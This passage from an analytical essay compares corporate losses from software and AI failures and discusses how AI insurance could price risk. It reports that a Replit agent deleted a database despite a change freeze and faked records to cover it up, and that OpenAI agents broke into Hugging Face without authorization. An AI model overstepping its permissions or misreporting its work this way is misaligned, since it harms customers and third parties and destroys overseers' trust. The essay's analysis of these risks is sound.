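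Cruise made matters worse by misleading the authorities, as some lawyers did after filing invented citations. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a statement from federal prosecutors, announced that Cruise would pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. Cruise lost $3.48 billion in 2023, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024), so the payment equaled about 75 minutes of its losses that year. The suspension must have cost Cruise far more than the payment did.

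GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, but it is unclear how much the collision contributed to the decision. GM had put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024, eight months after the collision. It explained the decision by citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. GM expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year.

I think the collision probably brought forward GM's decision to exit the robotaxi business, because it held Cruise back while Waymo was expanding. CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* reports that Waymo opened its service to everyone in Los Angeles in November 2024, a month after raising $5.6 billion. Given that funding, investors clearly had not turned against driverless taxis in general. Still, GM might have given up on a unit with such large losses even without the collision.

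### Language-model errors in assigned work

Known losses from language-model errors in assigned work have been much smaller relative to the size of the firms involved. In 2025, Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a report that contained AI errors. Air Canada had to honor a discount its chatbot had invented. Rabanser and colleagues also mention a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, but a city government has no competitors that could drive it out of business.

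The Replit case was more serious. Trout and colleagues report that the agent deleted the database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. The immediate damage was to the customer. Replit stayed in business and raised more money from investors within months.

These losses were small partly because a client can correct a report or refuse to pay for it. Knight's software sent nearly 90,000 orders a minute and committed the firm's own money. AI agents can now also place orders and move funds, so their worst errors may resemble Knight's more than Deloitte's, even though Knight's software did not use language models.

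### OpenAI after the breach of Hugging Face

AI suppliers can also suffer when their systems do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and it paused more work on its most capable models after another incident in September. It also shelved the planned release of a model that had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do in internal tests.

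A US senator opened an investigation into the breach. A separate federal inquiry into several AI companies had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, so the breach did not cause it. OpenAI's revenue seems to have kept growing. Axios reported a large increase in late September, citing unnamed sources.

So far, the main consequence for OpenAI seems to be delay, much of it self-imposed. A supplier that releases models later may grow more slowly than its rivals, so delay can affect selection. But three months is too short to judge the effect of the breach, since lawsuits and new rules can take years. OpenAI also released a new flagship model in September, which makes it hard to tell from revenue alone whether the breach drove customers away.

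Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the breach was not a mistake in assigned work. Air Canada's chatbot, by contrast, gave a wrong answer to a question it was supposed to answer. Replit's agent was doing assigned work but broke an explicit instruction. Trout and colleagues classify this as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agent did not behave as its developer or user intended.

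An unauthorized act may not be counted in an error rate, since an agent might complete every task correctly and still break into another company's computers while doing so. Customers also have less reason to leave a supplier over harm to a third party than over mistakes in the work they paid for.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Kind of failure | Loss or penalty | Relative size | What followed |
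|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Ordinary software fault | Over $460 million, plus a $12 million penalty | Loss about 30% of shareholders' equity | Rescued, then merged |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Price predictions | $304 million, with at least $240 million more expected | 17% to 18% of Zillow's cash and investments | Unit closed; main business grew |
| Cruise, 2023 | Driving software | License suspension, $500,000 payment and a settlement | Payment equal to 75 minutes of 2023 losses | Cut a quarter of staff; GM later ended taxi funding |
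| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | Language-model error | Refund of part of one fee | Very small | Stayed in business |
| Replit, 2025 | Language-model agent broke an instruction | Deleted customer database | Unknown | Stayed in business and raised capital |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Unauthorized act by language-model agents | Pauses, a shelved release and an investigation | Unknown | Revenue reportedly grew |

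None of these organizations ran out of money and disappeared. Zillow had another business, Cruise had a rich parent company, and Knight found investors within days. Many small firms have none of these, and a company of ten people that lost $900,000 to an AI error might close without any newspaper reporting it.

These are famous cases, so we cannot estimate a failure rate from them. To do that, we would need to know how many firms used similar systems without a severe error, and how many failed without anyone reporting the cause. There are also too few cases of each kind to show that ordinary software faults are more dangerous than language-model errors.

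The cases suggest that selection can remove a firm's owners or close one of its units without removing the technology. Another market maker took over Knight, and Waymo expanded as Cruise retreated. Both of these firms also relied heavily on automation. Better control over the same kind of system may have spread, but these cases don't show whether it did.

### How insurance could act before a loss

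In all these cases, the company paid after something went wrong. Insurance could make a risky firm pay earlier, because it replaces a rare large loss with a regular premium. Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that starts with the expected loss, which is the cost of an incident multiplied by its probability and the amount of use. The insurer then adjusts for the type of system, the industry and the risk of many claims at once, and adds its profit.

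Take a firm that gives performer B from the opening section 10,000 tasks a year. Its severe errors cost $90,000 a year on average. If the insurer adds 20% for the risk of simultaneous claims and keeps 10% of the premium as profit, the premium is

$90,000 × 1.2 / (1 − 0.1) = $120,000

The table compares this firm with one that relies on A and one that relies on B with a $50,000 spending cap. A's errors are small enough that the firm using it doesn't insure against them. With the cap, B's severe errors cost only $5,000 a year on average, so the premium falls to about $6,700. The figures include the cost of small errors and the $10,000 a year needed to run the cap.

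| | Cost in a year without a severe error, uninsured | Cost in every year, insured |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $100,000 (no insurance) |
| B | $10,000 | $130,000 |
| B with a $50,000 cap | $20,000 | about $27,000 |

Without insurance, B with no cap looks cheapest in about nine years out of ten. With insurance, it is the most expensive of the three from the first year, so selection would favor the firm with the cap before anyone had suffered a loss.

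But firms at risk of ruin may not want to buy the insurance. Under limited liability, an owner with $500,000 at stake pays an average of about $6 per task for B's errors without insurance and $13 with it. Insurance therefore works best if someone else requires it. Trout and colleagues point out that it is often a condition of doing business. Airlines, for example, can't lease aircraft without it.

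The insurer also has to tell careful firms from careless ones. Suppose half its customers have the spending cap and half don't, and it charges them all the average of the two premiums, about $63,000. The careful firms would pay more than nine times what their risk justifies. If they left, the insurer would have to charge the remaining firms $120,000. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

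Insurers could avoid it by testing each firm's AI system. Trout and colleagues recommend realistic trials to estimate how often a system fails, and deliberate attempts to break it to find out how bad a failure could be. Insurers could also check which powers an agent has. A precaution called the "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and sending information out or making important changes. An agent with all three might read a malicious email and send customer records to whoever wrote it.

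Premiums in other industries already depend on such precautions. Insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent computer security, and nuclear insurers use engineering reports to adjust premiums by up to about 40%.

Anesthesia is the most encouraging precedent. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled records of claims and used them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid premiums 15% to 25% lower. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%, so severe harm declined faster than other harm. Better equipment and training presumably helped too.

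The evidence from insurance against cyberattacks is more mixed. In a survey of German businesses, losses among insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. But more careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt whether cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because criminals may prefer to extort insured firms.

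### Exclusions and new cover

Most insurance for AI agents does not yet work this way. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that didn't mention AI but could still cover its errors. Insurers call this silent coverage. It weakens selection because a firm with a dangerous agent may pay the same premium as a firm with a safe agent or no agent.

Insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims from business liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own versions. US regulators have so far approved more than 80% of such filings.

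An exclusion stops the insurer from paying for a risk it never priced, but the firm must bear the whole loss. A careless firm again appears to have low costs until something goes wrong. Firms with careful owners may buy separate AI insurance, and Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects the exclusions to create demand for it.

Some insurers now sell AI cover as an add-on to existing policies, often with a low limit. Others sell separate policies that cover invented facts, leaked data, copyright claims and damage to reputation, with limits of up to $50 million. A $50 million policy would have covered about a ninth of Knight's loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need limits 10 to 100 times higher.

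They also describe the new policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, more than 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance against generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. For a firm that pays $50,000 a year for insurance, 10% is $5,000, which is close to the fair premium for B with a spending cap but far below the $120,000 for B without one.

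### Obstacles to insuring AI

Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and few such records exist for AI. Public databases of AI incidents rarely include the dollar cost of each incident. Insurers can use some figures from similar human mistakes, since a breach of copyright may cost much the same whether a person or a chatbot commits it. These figures are less useful for failures that people seldom cause, such as the same mistake on thousands of accounts in one afternoon.

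The systems also change quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete without help doubles about every four months. If that continued, the length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, and the firm might give the agent much riskier work than the insurer expected. They therefore recommend retesting systems every few months and basing premiums partly on how much a firm uses them.

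Losses that hit many firms at once are the hardest to insure, which is a particular problem because most firms rely on the same few model providers. Trout and colleagues suggest that, for now, policies should exclude losses caused by defects in the provider's model. This would protect insurers but leave firms without cover for a defect that hit them all at once. Insurers and firms could also argue about who was at fault, because without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the firm's settings caused an error.

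The insurer and the firm could also disagree about how many events had occurred. Suppose an AI agent gives the same wrong advice to 1,000 customers, each of whom loses $5,000, and the firm's policy pays up to $1 million per event. The insurer pays $1 million if the advice counts as one event and $5 million if it counts as 1,000. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

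Insurers may also be misjudging their customers. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey believed that the firms they insured managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents. The surveys used different questions, and underwriters may have turned away the worst firms, but the gap is large enough to suggest some overconfidence.

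### Do buyers punish unreliability?

Selection could also happen without insurance if buyers avoided unreliable AI. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But people can keep using a product despite their concerns.

In a survey of business leaders, about 60% said they had intentionally slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. This comes closer to measuring behavior, but it is self-reported, and a leader whose project was late for other reasons might prefer to describe the delay as caution.

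Businesses' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, which suggests a weaker reaction. Both findings could be true, since spending might have grown even faster without worries about errors. Firms might also have held back on risky work while spending heavily on tasks where mistakes do little harm. That would be a sensible way to punish unreliability, but total spending would not show it.

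Total spending also can't show whether customers leave one supplier for a more reliable one, and selection among suppliers depends on such switching. Knight described a loss of confidence of this kind, but its customers and trading partners were probably worried about its ability to pay its debts as well as its software. Cruise's passengers had little chance to react before regulators took its driverless cars off the road in California.

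A better test would follow the customers of several AI suppliers before and after a publicized failure, and compare their contract renewals with those at similar suppliers that had no failure. It should also count customers who kept the supplier but removed the agent's access to money or data, because that would make the next failure less harmful even if the supplier's revenue did not change.
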